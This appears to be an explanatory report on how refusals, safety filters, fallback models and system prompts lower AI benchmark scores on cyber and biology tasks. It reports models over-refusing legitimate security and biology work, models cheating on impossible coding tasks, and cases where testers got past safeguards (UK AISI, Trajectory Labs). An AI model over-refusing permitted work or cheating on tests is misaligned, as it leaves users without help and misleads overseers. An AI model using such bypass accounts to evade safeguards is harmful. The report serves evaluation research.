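The September 2026 figures come from a setup closer to what customers use, because Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Claude Code, though in a stripped-down "bare" mode. This version of the benchmark has 66 tasks, many of them in scientific computing and advanced engineering. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% over 660 runs and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% over 990. Anthropic puts the standard error of each score at 1.6 to 2 points, so the 5.1-point gap is about twice its own standard error. Anthropic doesn't report a fallback share with these scores, so the score difference per affected run can't be calculated.

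Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's filters produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, yet the gap on this benchmark is larger for the newer pair (5.1 points against 3). This increase is too small to mean much. The public leaderboard lists Fable 5 at 44.5% on the same benchmark, 2.5 points above Anthropic's own figure, so two tests of one product can differ by almost as much as the older pair's 3-point gap. But the unfiltered version scored higher in all five comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

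Rerouting was even more common on FrontierBench v0.1, a set of 74 hard tasks from the team behind Terminal-Bench. In tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, the filters flagged 42% of Fable 5's requests, spread over 26% of its runs. Those runs must have averaged at least twice as many requests as the others. Either long runs give the filters more chances to flag a request, or the weaker model needs more steps once it takes over.

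On the same benchmark, the filters flagged only 5% of the requests to Opus 5, in 4% of its runs. Davidovich and colleagues instead counted more flagged runs for Opus 5 (39) than for Fable 5 (7). They counted only refusals that reached the harness, and the fallback kept most of Fable 5's flags from reaching it. Comparing the two products by visible refusals would therefore make Opus 5's filters look stricter.

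A low refusal rate on coding tasks doesn't guarantee a low rate on other harmless material. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* tested Opus 5 on induction questions, which ask for the general rule behind some examples, and the filter refused all 27 in the pilot.

Rerouting may have changed the order of the models on FrontierBench. Fable 5 scored 33.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.5% without a single flag, and Opus 4.8 scored 18.7%. Suppose that Fable 5's affected runs passed at Opus 4.8's average rate. Its other runs must then have passed at a rate of

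(33.7 − 0.26 × 18.7) ÷ 0.74 ≈ 39%

If Fable 5 had done as well on the affected tasks as on the others, it would have scored about 39% without the filters, slightly ahead of Sol. This estimate assumes that the affected tasks were of average difficulty and that Opus 4.8 in effect decided the outcome of each. Anthropic published no Mythos 5 score with these results to check the estimate against.

Safeguards can also keep a product off a benchmark. ProgramBench gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation, and asks it to write source code that behaves the same way. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 passed between 84% and 93% of the hidden tests, depending on how many working sessions it had. Anthropic gave no result for Fable 5 because the model's cybersecurity filters block this kind of work. By September, Anthropic had listed a ProgramBench score of 86.3% for Fable 5,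 again without a fallback share. Averages of paired scores exclude any benchmark that the filters block completely, so the gaps on the published coding benchmarks are small partly because the tasks where the loss would be greatest are left out.

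## How much do safeguards lower scores on cyber and biology tasks?

Safeguards can remove almost all of a model's score on tasks that involve attacking software. On biology tasks, they may remove a few points or the whole score, depending mainly on whether another model takes over after a block. Few direct measurements exist for either subject, so most estimates come from comparing a model with its replacement or from counting refusals.

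### The Firefox exploit test

While working with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, Anthropic developed a test of how well agents write exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to take control of it. The agent gets crashes in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories, and has to turn one into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. The test uses Firefox's JavaScript engine without the full browser's sandbox and other protections, so a pass does not mean that the attack would work on a real user. Each model makes five runs per category, 250 in all.

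Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 runs (88.4%). Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback model at the time, did so in 8.8% of runs in the same harness. The gap is partly due to scoring, because both percentages count only full exploits and Opus 4.8 often gained only partial control of the program, which earns half credit. The agent can choose which of the supplied crashes to develop, so many of the 221 successes may rely on the same few flaws.

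Anthropic published no score for Fable 5 on this test or any of its other cyber capability tests. It says the classifiers fired consistently on all of them, and concludes that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8. If so, the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on the Firefox test by about 80 points.

The true loss could be smaller, because Opus 4.8 continues from whatever Fable 5 did before the first flag, or larger, because Opus 4.8's own cyber safeguards may block a customer who lacks the verified access that Anthropic recommends for such work.

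Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is much smaller on some of Anthropic's other cyber tests:

| Test | Mythos 5, filters lifted | Opus 4.8 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, full working exploits | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 |
| ExploitBench, steps towards an exploit | 78% | 40% | 38 |
| OSS-Fuzz, partial control or better | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 |
| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 |

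In OSS-Fuzz, the agent searches open-source programs for flaws without hints, and the table counts the programs in which it could at least corrupt memory in a useful way. CyberGym gives the agent a description of a known flaw and asks it to trigger that flaw. Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at triggering known flaws, but far worse at completing an attack.

The loss therefore depends on the replacement as much as on the filter. Write f for the share of runs that the filters flag, M for the unfiltered model's score on those runs, and F for the fallback model's score on them. If the fallback model in effect decides the outcome of every flagged run, then:

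loss with a fallback = f × (M − F)

loss without a fallback = f × M

On ExploitBench, f was 99.3%. If f was also close to 1 on the other tests, safeguards lower Fable 5's score on the Firefox test by about 80 points with a fallback model and 88 without one, and its score on CyberGym by about 6 points with a fallback and 84 without. A tester using the plain API without fallback could therefore record a CyberGym score near zero, while one whose harness switches models could record about 78%.

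### Fable 5 against an automated attacker

Anthropic published one cyber result for Fable 5 itself, from a test of its safeguards. An automated attacker, built on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, tried to get a target model to carry out short offensive tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could rewind or restart the conversation after a block. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the ability.

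With their standard safeguards on, Opus 4.7 completed 73% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 completed 57%, and Fable 5 completed 5%. Fable 5's underlying model is stronger than Opus 4.7, so it could presumably have completed at least 73% without its filters, which would mean the filters lowered its score by at least 68 points. The fallback to Opus 4.8 was probably off, since that model would otherwise have finished many of the blocked tasks.

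The newest and most capable model had the lowest completion rate of the three, so someone who saw only these rates would probably rank the models' hacking skills in the wrong order.

### Refusal rates from 0% to 100%

Anthropic's results mostly concern filters outside the model. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Gray Swan AI, shows how much refusals can vary between models on identical tasks. The researchers gave eight models web security challenges themed on government, healthcare, the power grid and transport. They ran all eight in OpenAI's Codex harness, so the Claude and Gemini results do not describe Anthropic's and Google's own products.

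The challenges have three levels:

- **Easy:** 20 bare practice servers, which the agent reaches either at a local address on the test machine or at what looks like a real website's address.
- **Medium:** the same kinds of flaws, on detailed pages that the researchers insert into real websites through a proxy. The visitor sees the real site with a few extra pages, but only inside the test.
- **Hard:** existing features of real websites. The agent may only look around and plan a security assessment, and nobody knows whether there is a flaw to find.

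Refusal@1 is the share of Easy challenges that a model refuses when the practice server appears at a real website's address. The researchers then combine this rate, R, with P, the model's success rate at the local address, to get Utility@1:

Utility@1 = P × (1 − R)

Dividing utility by 1 − R recovers the success rate P, unless the model refuses everything or nearly everything.

| Model | Refusal@1 (Easy) | Utility@1 (Easy) | Recovered P (Easy) | Refusals (Medium, real address) | Refusals (Hard) |
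|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 74% | 85% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 24% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 13% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% or less | 4% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 0% | – | 5% or less | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 0% | – | 21% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | – | 62% | 13% |

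Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 are about equally skilled on the Easy challenges, with success rates between 80% and 87% on the ones they didn't refuse. Their utility scores are 74%, 24% and 13%, respectively. If the models would have succeeded equally often on the challenges they refused, refusals lowered Opus 4.5's score by about 74 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by about 11. A ranking by utility would put Gemini 3.1 Pro far ahead of Opus 4.5, which is probably about as skilled.

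The bottom of the ranking is just as misleading. Nemotron and GPT-5.2 both score at or near zero, but Nemotron attempts almost every task and fails, while GPT-5.2 refuses them all. The researchers attribute Nemotron's failures to weak general agent skills; for example, it issues malformed commands and stops too soon.

A tester cannot correct a score for refusals by looking up a model's usual refusal rate, because the rate changes with the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every Easy challenge and no Medium ones, although the Medium sites look more real. The Medium and Hard instructions set out a scope and rules of engagement, which the researchers found very effective at getting models to comply. GPT-5.2's refusal rate fell from 100% on Easy to 62% on Medium and 13% on Hard. The Hard figure has a margin of error of 13 points, so the true rate could be close to zero.

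### Rankings that mix skill with willingness

Later cyber benchmarks have the same problem. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 430 tasks based on known flaws. Each task has three stages: find and explain the flaw, demonstrate that it is real, and turn it into an attack. The benchmark treats explanations as safe and attacks as risky. Security experts sorted the demonstrations by how much work an attacker would still have to do.

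Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request and between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rarely refused and had the highest success rates, 62–68% on safe tasks and 59–64% on risky ones.

Saebo and colleagues attribute the open-weight models' lead to both willingness and skill, but the success rates alone cannot show how much each contributes. A model that refuses 62% of safe requests can pass at most 38% of them, however skilled it is.

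Switching the filters off does not necessarily solve the problem. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 898 exploit tasks through trusted-access programmes, with safeguards disabled. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks in Claude Code, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, solved 15. Opus 4.7 also stopped much sooner, after an average of 14 minutes and 54 model calls, compared with 67 minutes and 286 calls for Opus 4.6.

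For the other six models in the study, the average run took more calls than the average successful run, presumably because agents keep trying on tasks they can't solve. Opus 4.7's average run took about half as many calls as its average successful run, so many of its failures must have come early. Refusals by the model would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to give up easily. Anthropic worked with the researchers on the Opus 4.6 runs but apparently not on the Opus 4.7 runs, so the two sets of runs may have had different access.

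Blocks also make scores from commercial harnesses more uncertain. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of finding flaws in mobile software, two Claude Code agents ran into provider blocks in 66 runs. Eleven of these runs still succeeded, because the agent had saved its exploit before the block or continued afterwards, so the blocks prevented at most 55 successes. For Opus 5, the block was the last turn in 31 of 42 affected runs. Claude Code can therefore sometimes continue after a block, although none of its flagged runs did so in the Terminal-Bench study by Davidovich and colleagues. *MobileCybench* says that both agents' scores reflect exploit skill and blocking together, and does not estimate the scores without blocks.

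Safety filters can also lower scores on defensive benchmarks. *CWE-bench* (2026) ranks eleven models on 250 security tasks in Claude Code, Codex and two other harnesses, and counts an attempt as a failure if a safety filter blocks it.

### Biology scores with and without safeguards

The June system card includes biology scores for Mythos 5 but none for Fable 5. The closest substitute is again a comparison with Opus 4.8. In these tests, both models could run code and install scientific software:

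| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMysteryBench, problems that human experts solved | 83.9% | 80.4% | 3.5 |
| BioMysteryBench, problems that they did not solve | 46.1% | 40.0% | 6.1 |
| SpatialBench Verified, gene activity across a tissue | 69.2% | 66.6% | 2.6 |
| SingleCellBench, gene activity in single cells | 59.3% | 58.2% | 1.1 |
| Structural biology, open-ended questions | 87.2% | 79.0% | 8.2 |

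If Fable 5's filters sent all of these biology tasks to Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 answered them all, the score would fall by 1 to 8 points. That is far less than on the Firefox test, because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Fable 5 at this kind of biology. If the filters blocked every task and no other model answered, the score would be zero.

The low estimate assumes that the replacement model will attempt the task, but Opus 4.8 also refused Terminal-Bench's protein-design task. By August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5 instead. Fable 5's biology scores could therefore have changed over the summer even if its weights did not.

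These tests measure useful research skills. For tasks closer to known biological weapons, Anthropic used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5. That version scored 0.77 and 0.91 out of 1 on two long virology tasks, but again there is no Fable 5 score for comparison. There is little evidence on how much the filters lower biology scores. Most of it comes from outside tests that count refusals, and those counts give only an upper limit on the loss.

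### Refusals by biology agents

According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's filters seem to have caused refusals on almost 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions that the testing company Vals AI ran at launch. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on only about 8% of tasks in a broad index, mostly on science questions.

Later refusal rates for Fable 5.1 are lower but depend on the harness. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports tests by the company that developed SpatialBench. On SpatialBench Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. If a model would solve 69% of the tasks without refusals, as Mythos 5 did, and the refused tasks are of average difficulty, refusals alone would lower its score to about 35% in Pi and 57% in Claude Code, a difference of about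 22 points.

Claude Code's automatic fallback may hide some of Fable 5.1's refusals, but it can't fully explain the differences between harnesses. With Opus 5, LatchBio found more refusals in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity.

The refused tasks may not be of average difficulty. In LatchBio's tests, the filters allowed genomic tasks that needed no interpretation, such as counting the differences between a sample and a reference. If the filters mostly block tasks that call for biological judgement, the score on the remaining tasks is a poor measure of that skill.

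Refusals also vary sharply between tasks and model generations. *ABC-Bench* (2026) has three agent tasks related to biosecurity. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the task about getting past the safety screening of DNA orders. Only GPT-5.4 ever refused the task about programming a laboratory robot. The older Claude Sonnet 4 never refused on any task. If refusals counted as zero, Sonnet's scores on the screening task would make it appear to have lost an ability between version 4 and version 4.6.

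*BioTIER* (2026) found the same change in a much larger set of 52 models, using single high-risk biology prompts rather than agent tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the response the benchmark requires, generally a refusal, to 28.1% of the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 96.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate, 5.6%. When the researchers retested some of the models, only Claude Opus 4.8 kept its earlier score, so even a recent refusal rate may be out of date.

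Safeguards could still lower scores if a benchmark dropped the tasks that look dangerous. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) compares routine research tasks, adapted from published work, with red-team tasks that experts wrote to resemble misuse without using obvious warning terms. Most combinations of model and harness refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team tasks, and most had more provider blocks than model refusals. The filters may be reacting to technical vocabulary, which is common in harmless research. A benchmark of only legitimate biology tasks could therefore lose more runs to safeguards than one that tests for misuse.

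### Refusals as intended behaviour

A provider can argue that refusing these tasks is a success. Anthropic says it accepted that its safeguards would hinder legitimate biologists because misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic. By the same reasoning, a product that completes 9% of Firefox exploits is safer to sell than one that completes 88%.

Some refusals are unintended. Providers do not set out to block routine research, but even specialists find it hard to separate safe work from risky work. Saebo and colleagues compared pairs of expert ratings of the same demonstration and found that the two experts disagreed about whether it was safe or risky in nearly one in five pairs.

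A model's refusal of a task, even when appropriate, is not evidence that it can't do the task. For its risk assessment, Anthropic ran the cyber capability tests on Mythos 5 with safeguards off. Its claim that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 applies to the product as shipped, with filters on, and depends on attackers not getting past those filters.

The safeguards have held fairly well so far. A public contest on a similar set of safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts by early June 2026 and produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single task. But UK AISI found a way to get answers to individual offensive questions from Fable 5 within hours. About two days later, it could sometimes get several steps of an attack, though not reliably a complete one. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an earlier method and got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw despite safeguards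 much like Fable 5's.

An attacker who steals the model's weights does not have to get past the filters. Anthropic thinks that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unfiltered biological capabilities, for instance by theft, but does not believe that such states are currently prioritising this. Fable 5's refusal rate does not indicate what such a state could do with the stolen model.

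## What difference do system prompts and stated authorisation make?

A product's *system prompt* contains instructions that the harness sends to the model before the user's task. It usually describes the tools, how the agent should work, and any subjects the agent should avoid. Developers train models to follow these instructions throughout a conversation, so a harness can cause a refusal by including one sentence that restricts security work, even if the same model would attempt the task under another prompt.

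### The security line in Claude Code

Anthropic does not seem to publish Claude Code's system prompt, so the known wording comes from users who captured it. In July 2025, a user called iainlane posted one such copy, *Claude Code system prompt*. It includes the instruction "Assist with defensive security tasks only," followed by an instruction to refuse to write or improve code that someone could use maliciously.

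Anthropic later loosened the instruction. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a capture from 9 December 2025, allows "authorized security testing, defensive security, CTF challenges, and educational contexts". (CTF, or capture the flag, is a type of hacking contest.) It still rules out destructive techniques and attacks on many targets at once, and requires "clear authorization context" for dual-use work such as exploit development. Another user's capture from early 2026, *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, has the same instruction. Anthropic may have changed it again since.

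An agent that follows the July wording should refuse to write an exploit, but one that follows the December wording should write it if the task description makes clear that the exercise is a contest or an approved test. Many benchmark tasks contain only technical instructions, so an agent might refuse a task that it would solve if the description included a sentence giving that context. None of the captures comes with test results, so the size of the effect is unknown.

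### xAI's refusal policy

In 2025, xAI put a refusal policy into the system prompt of its Grok models. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) says that this "greatly reduces response rate on harmful queries", because the model reasons about the policy before it answers. With the policy in place, Grok 4 answered 0% of harmful chat requests and 14% of the requests in AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out fraud, cybercrime and other malicious tasks. The card doesn't give the rates without the policy, so outsiders can't tell how large the reduction was.

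One outside test supports the direction of the effect. CyberScoop reported that the company SplxAI tested Grok 4 on more than 1,000 attack scenarios and found it very easy to jailbreak without a system prompt.

The 0% figure also needs correcting. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) discloses that the company's earlier cards covered only the English prompts in a test set of six languages. On the full set, with its production system prompt, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests with reasoning and 5% without.

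xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes a model built for coding agents. xAI placed a fixed safety text ahead of any system prompt that a customer wrote and trained the model to give the safety text priority. A tester who supplied a neutral prompt would therefore still have been testing the model with xAI's policy attached. xAI also found that the fixed text made the model less likely to invent non-existent policies while reasoning. Removing a safety instruction might therefore make a model refuse more often on some tasks.

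The same card doesn't make clear whether the fixed safety text was present when Grok Code Fast 1 solved 22.5% of the hacking challenges in CyBench. It says that all evaluations included that text, but also that xAI removed safeguards before testing dangerous capabilities.

The newer cards don't include the missing comparison either. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) instead reports a test of a system prompt that encourages misuse. In simulated agent tasks, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse 18% of the time under the ordinary setup and 32% of the time with the altered prompt. The older Grok 4 stayed at 16% in both conditions, and Grok 4.1 fell from 24% to 20%. xAI attributes Grok 4.20's increase to its better instruction following. If that is right, a restrictive line in the system prompt may also have a stronger effect on newer models than on older ones.

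### Measured effects of adding an instruction

Three developers have published before-and-after figures for an added instruction, though none of them concerns refusals of security work.

The evidence closest to a coding agent comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised in the third-party digest *Claude Code*. Anthropic gave its models coding problems with no honest solution, in a harness with tools similar to those in Anthropic's Claude Code, and counted how often they cheated with and without an instruction not to. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports the effect of adding an instruction to answer truthfully. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight coding model and tests a prompt that made the model reason through four steps, including checking whether the request conflicted with its existing knowledge.

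| Model | Measure | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cheating on impossible tasks | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cheating on impossible tasks | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cheating on impossible tasks | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | Dishonest answers | 47% | 21% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | Dishonest answers | 63% | 54% |
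| Code World Model | Honest answers | 44.8% | 56.8% |

The effects range from 7.5 to 26 points. They differ between models given the same type of instruction, and even between two modes of one model. A tester therefore can't correct one product's score by subtracting a prompt effect measured on another product.

An instruction can also have side effects. Meta warns that its honesty prompt may lower performance on other tasks, which it did not measure.

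A system prompt can affect test results even if it has no safety content. Code World Model's default prompt says only that the model is a helpful assistant and should reason before responding. Meta tried several prompts in each subject and reported the best result. It used no system prompt for the text-only chemistry and biology tests because the model appeared to do better without one.

Taking the best score from several prompts is a simple form of elicitation, but it inflates the result slightly because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. This error is cautious when the claim is that an agent can't do a task, because it makes the agent look more capable.

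### Does it help to say that the work is authorised?

The December version of Claude Code's prompt makes authorisation a condition for some tasks. However, the largest study of stated authorisation found that sentences such as "this is an approved exercise" did not prevent refusals.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests for legitimate defensive work from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

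The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. It was 43.8% for system hardening (fixing weak settings before an attacker finds them), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for reading logs. Requests that contained attack-related words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests.

These differences may be overstated. The researchers searched the responses for typical refusal phrases, including "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware could easily contain. In a check of 200 responses, the search flagged 100, but the published agreement figures imply that human readers judged that 35 of those were not refusals. If such false alarms are more common on security topics, they inflate both the 43.8% and the ratio. The researchers also don't describe matching the two groups by content, so the requests with attack words may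 have asked for riskier things.

Refusals seem to depend on the overall meaning of a request rather than on particular words. A statistical model that used the overall meaning of each request predicted refusals fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that used only the presence of attack words and authorisation statements scored 0.57. Replacing "exploit" with a milder word in a benchmark's instructions may therefore do little to reduce refusals.

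Requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the others. Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when a request looked suspicious, which would produce this difference even if the statement had no effect. Campbell and colleagues therefore rewrote requests without the statement, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

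That is better evidence, but some of the refused requests that the researchers rewrote would probably have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, because models do not always give the same answer twice. The paper describes no control in which the same requests were resubmitted unchanged.

The refusal rate was 50% for requests that contained both attack words and a statement of authorisation. The published percentages imply that this group had only about ten requests, so the rate could easily have been much higher or lower.

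Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, summarises the paper on Scale AI's website and concludes that authorisation makes refusals worse. The data support only the weaker conclusion that it does not reliably help. He also calls the 12.2% outright refusals, but that figure includes deflections and vague answers.

The result may not carry over to current coding agents, because the three models are old and each request was a single chat message without tools. In the newer Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan tests, agents refused far less often when the instructions set out a scope and rules of engagement, though those tasks also differed in other ways. A detailed description of what the agent may attack might reduce refusals more than a bare claim of permission. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreak attempts.

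### Comparing two prompts on the same model

A test report should include the exact system prompt and the harness version, because the prompt's wording changes between releases. It should also include any instructions the harness inserts later, for instance alongside each file the agent reads.

To measure the effect of a restrictive line, a tester can run the same model on the same tasks with the product's system prompt and with a copy that omits only that line. Replacing the whole prompt would also remove the agent's instructions for using its tools, which could lower the score and cancel out the gain from fewer refusals. The tester can then repeat both runs with a statement of authorisation in the task, since a line like Claude Code's may make that statement matter more.

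Suppose that the agent attempts each of n tasks once under each prompt. Let b be the number of tasks that it passes only with the neutral prompt, and c the number that it passes only with the product's prompt. Then:

effect of the restriction = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

With 100 security tasks, b = 14 and c = 4, the restriction lowers the score by 10 points, with a standard error of about 4. The true effect could plausibly be from 2 to 18 points, so a tester would want more security tasks or several runs of each. Adding ordinary programming tasks wouldn't help much, because the restriction should rarely affect them and they would dilute the average.

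This comparison leaves in place the model's refusal training, any text the provider adds itself (as xAI did with Grok Code Fast 1), and the provider's classifiers, because they check the traffic whichever prompt the harness sends. The prompt's wording might even affect the classifiers, if they read it with the rest of the conversation.

A small difference in results between the two prompts can therefore be misleading. Classifiers flagged nearly all of Fable 5's attempts on ExploitBench, so a restrictive line in the prompt could have made little visible difference there even if, without classifiers, it would have stopped most attempts.

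Two xAI model cards show how much a product's safeguards can together lower a benchmark score. In the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (July 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.0% on CyberGym because it refused to reproduce any of the flaws. In the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026), it scores 78.1% because xAI used Anthropic's own result, obtained without safeguards. The July card does not identify which safeguard caused the zero. If a neutral system prompt had raised the score, the original system prompt would have been at least partly responsible. If the score had stayed at zero, the cause could have been the model's training, the classifiers or both, and a tester can separate those only with access to a version that lacks one of them.

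## What do tests of models without refusals or filters show?

Developers keep versions of their models that lack some safeguards, and outside evaluators can sometimes use them. Testing such a version can show whether a safeguard lowered a model's score, but only if the tester knows which other safeguards are still in place.

### Which safeguards each version lacks

A helpful-only model has no refusal training, so it should attempt tasks that the released model declines. The provider's filters can still block its traffic unless the provider turns them off. With classifiers-off access, the provider turns off the filters, but the model keeps its trained refusals. A restricted-access version loosens safeguards for approved users, often only partly and only in one subject.

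| Version | Trained refusals | Provider's filters |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped product | Present | On |
| Released model, classifiers off | Present | Off |
| Helpful-only model | Mostly gone | On or off, depending on the access |
| Restricted-access version | Present or reduced | Looser, usually in one subject |

A tester who picks a version with only the filters removed may still get almost all the refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models respond to requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, an access level for approved defenders that removes the cyber filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol and trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

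The model's own training caused nearly all the refusals on these requests, and removing the filters gained half a point. The Terminal-Bench runs by Davidovich and colleagues suggest that on ordinary-looking tasks, the filters cause more of the blocking than the training does. When OpenAI's filter interrupted Sol and the run resumed, Sol usually passed, so the model itself was not refusing. Access with classifiers off therefore probably helps more on tasks that merely resemble attacks than on openly offensive ones.

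OpenAI's completion rate counts responses rather than working exploits, so it measures how often a model complies. A jump from 2% to 95% therefore doesn't mean that the newer model is more skilled.

### Did refusal hide ability or inability?

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) separated the two in an experiment on three small code models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They asked each model to rewrite a safe Python program with an SQL injection flaw, a common weakness that lets an attacker send commands to a database. Security researchers want such programs as training data for tools that detect flaws.

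The researchers used 70 programs, made up of 20 longer web applications and 50 short snippets. They tested three models, each in its original form and in a version they had altered to stop refusing. Each version made three attempts per program, for a total of 1,260 replies. A reply succeeded if at least one of three automated code checkers found the flaw and two of the researchers then confirmed it.

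| Model | Programs | Refusals, original | Success, original | Success, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Web applications | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3B | Snippets | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| 7B | Web applications | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7B | Snippets | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 14B | Web applications | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| 14B | Snippets | 100% | 0% | 97% |

Without refusals, the 14B model beats the 7B model on snippets and roughly ties with it on web applications. It was almost fully able to do the task, but the zeros in its original scores made it look like the least capable of the three models.

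The 3B model had rarely refused, and its score hardly changed. In its failed attempts, it often copied the safe program and added a comment, or edited code unrelated to the database. Carleo and colleagues conclude that it understood the instruction but couldn't carry it out. This finding applies to single replies without tools, and an agent that can run its code and try again might do better.

The 7B model's results on web applications can be used to check the correction that divides a success rate by the share of tasks attempted. The original model refused 44 of 60 requests and succeeded on 13 of the other 16, for a corrected rate of 81%. With refusals removed, it succeeded on 54 of 60, or 90%. The 9-point difference is within the chance error of about 10 points for a rate based on 16 replies.

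The 7B model also refused far more often on web applications than on snippets, although the instruction to add the flaw was the same. A tester who piloted only on snippets would have seen a 5% refusal rate and concluded that refusals hardly mattered.

Altering a model can damage it, and failures caused by the damage would look like inability. Carleo and colleagues therefore accepted an altered version only if it refused at most 5% of a separate set of harmful prompts and still handled harmless text about as well as the original. Even so, success fell slightly in all three rows of the table where the original had refused little or nothing. Each drop is small enough to be due to chance, but the researchers acknowledge that the alteration may have slightly reduced the models' skill.

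The success rates also depend heavily on the code checkers. The published counts imply that the researchers confirmed all 473 replies from the altered models that a checker flagged, so their manual review did not change any rate. They did not review unflagged replies, so a reply whose flaw the checkers missed counted as a failure. This could matter most for the 3B model, since the checkers flagged nothing in 123 of its 210 replies.

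### Larger models and extra training

The difference between the 3B and 14B models fits an earlier result covering a much wider range of sizes. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared models from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. They define the *safety gap* as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate that capability as a product:

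effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the model's score on harmless multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The researchers read the answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each option, so they get an answer even if the model would have refused. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers.

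Suppose a large model has an accuracy of 80%, and removing its safeguards raises its compliance from 10% to 90%. Its effective dangerous capability, the product of the two, rises from 0.08 to 0.72. For a small model with an accuracy of 40% and the same change in compliance, it rises from 0.04 to 0.36. The large model's gap is twice as large, even though both models refused equally often.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widened as models grew. A low score from a shipped product is therefore weaker evidence of inability for a large model than for a small one, because refusals may hide more of the large model's ability.

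But the estimate is crude. A model that guesses among four options gets 25% right, so a model with no relevant knowledge would still get a result above zero if it complied with every request. The formula also assumes that skill at multiple-choice questions carries over to giving accurate instructions. The researchers knew of no public test that measured this ability directly, and thought publishing one could be dangerous.

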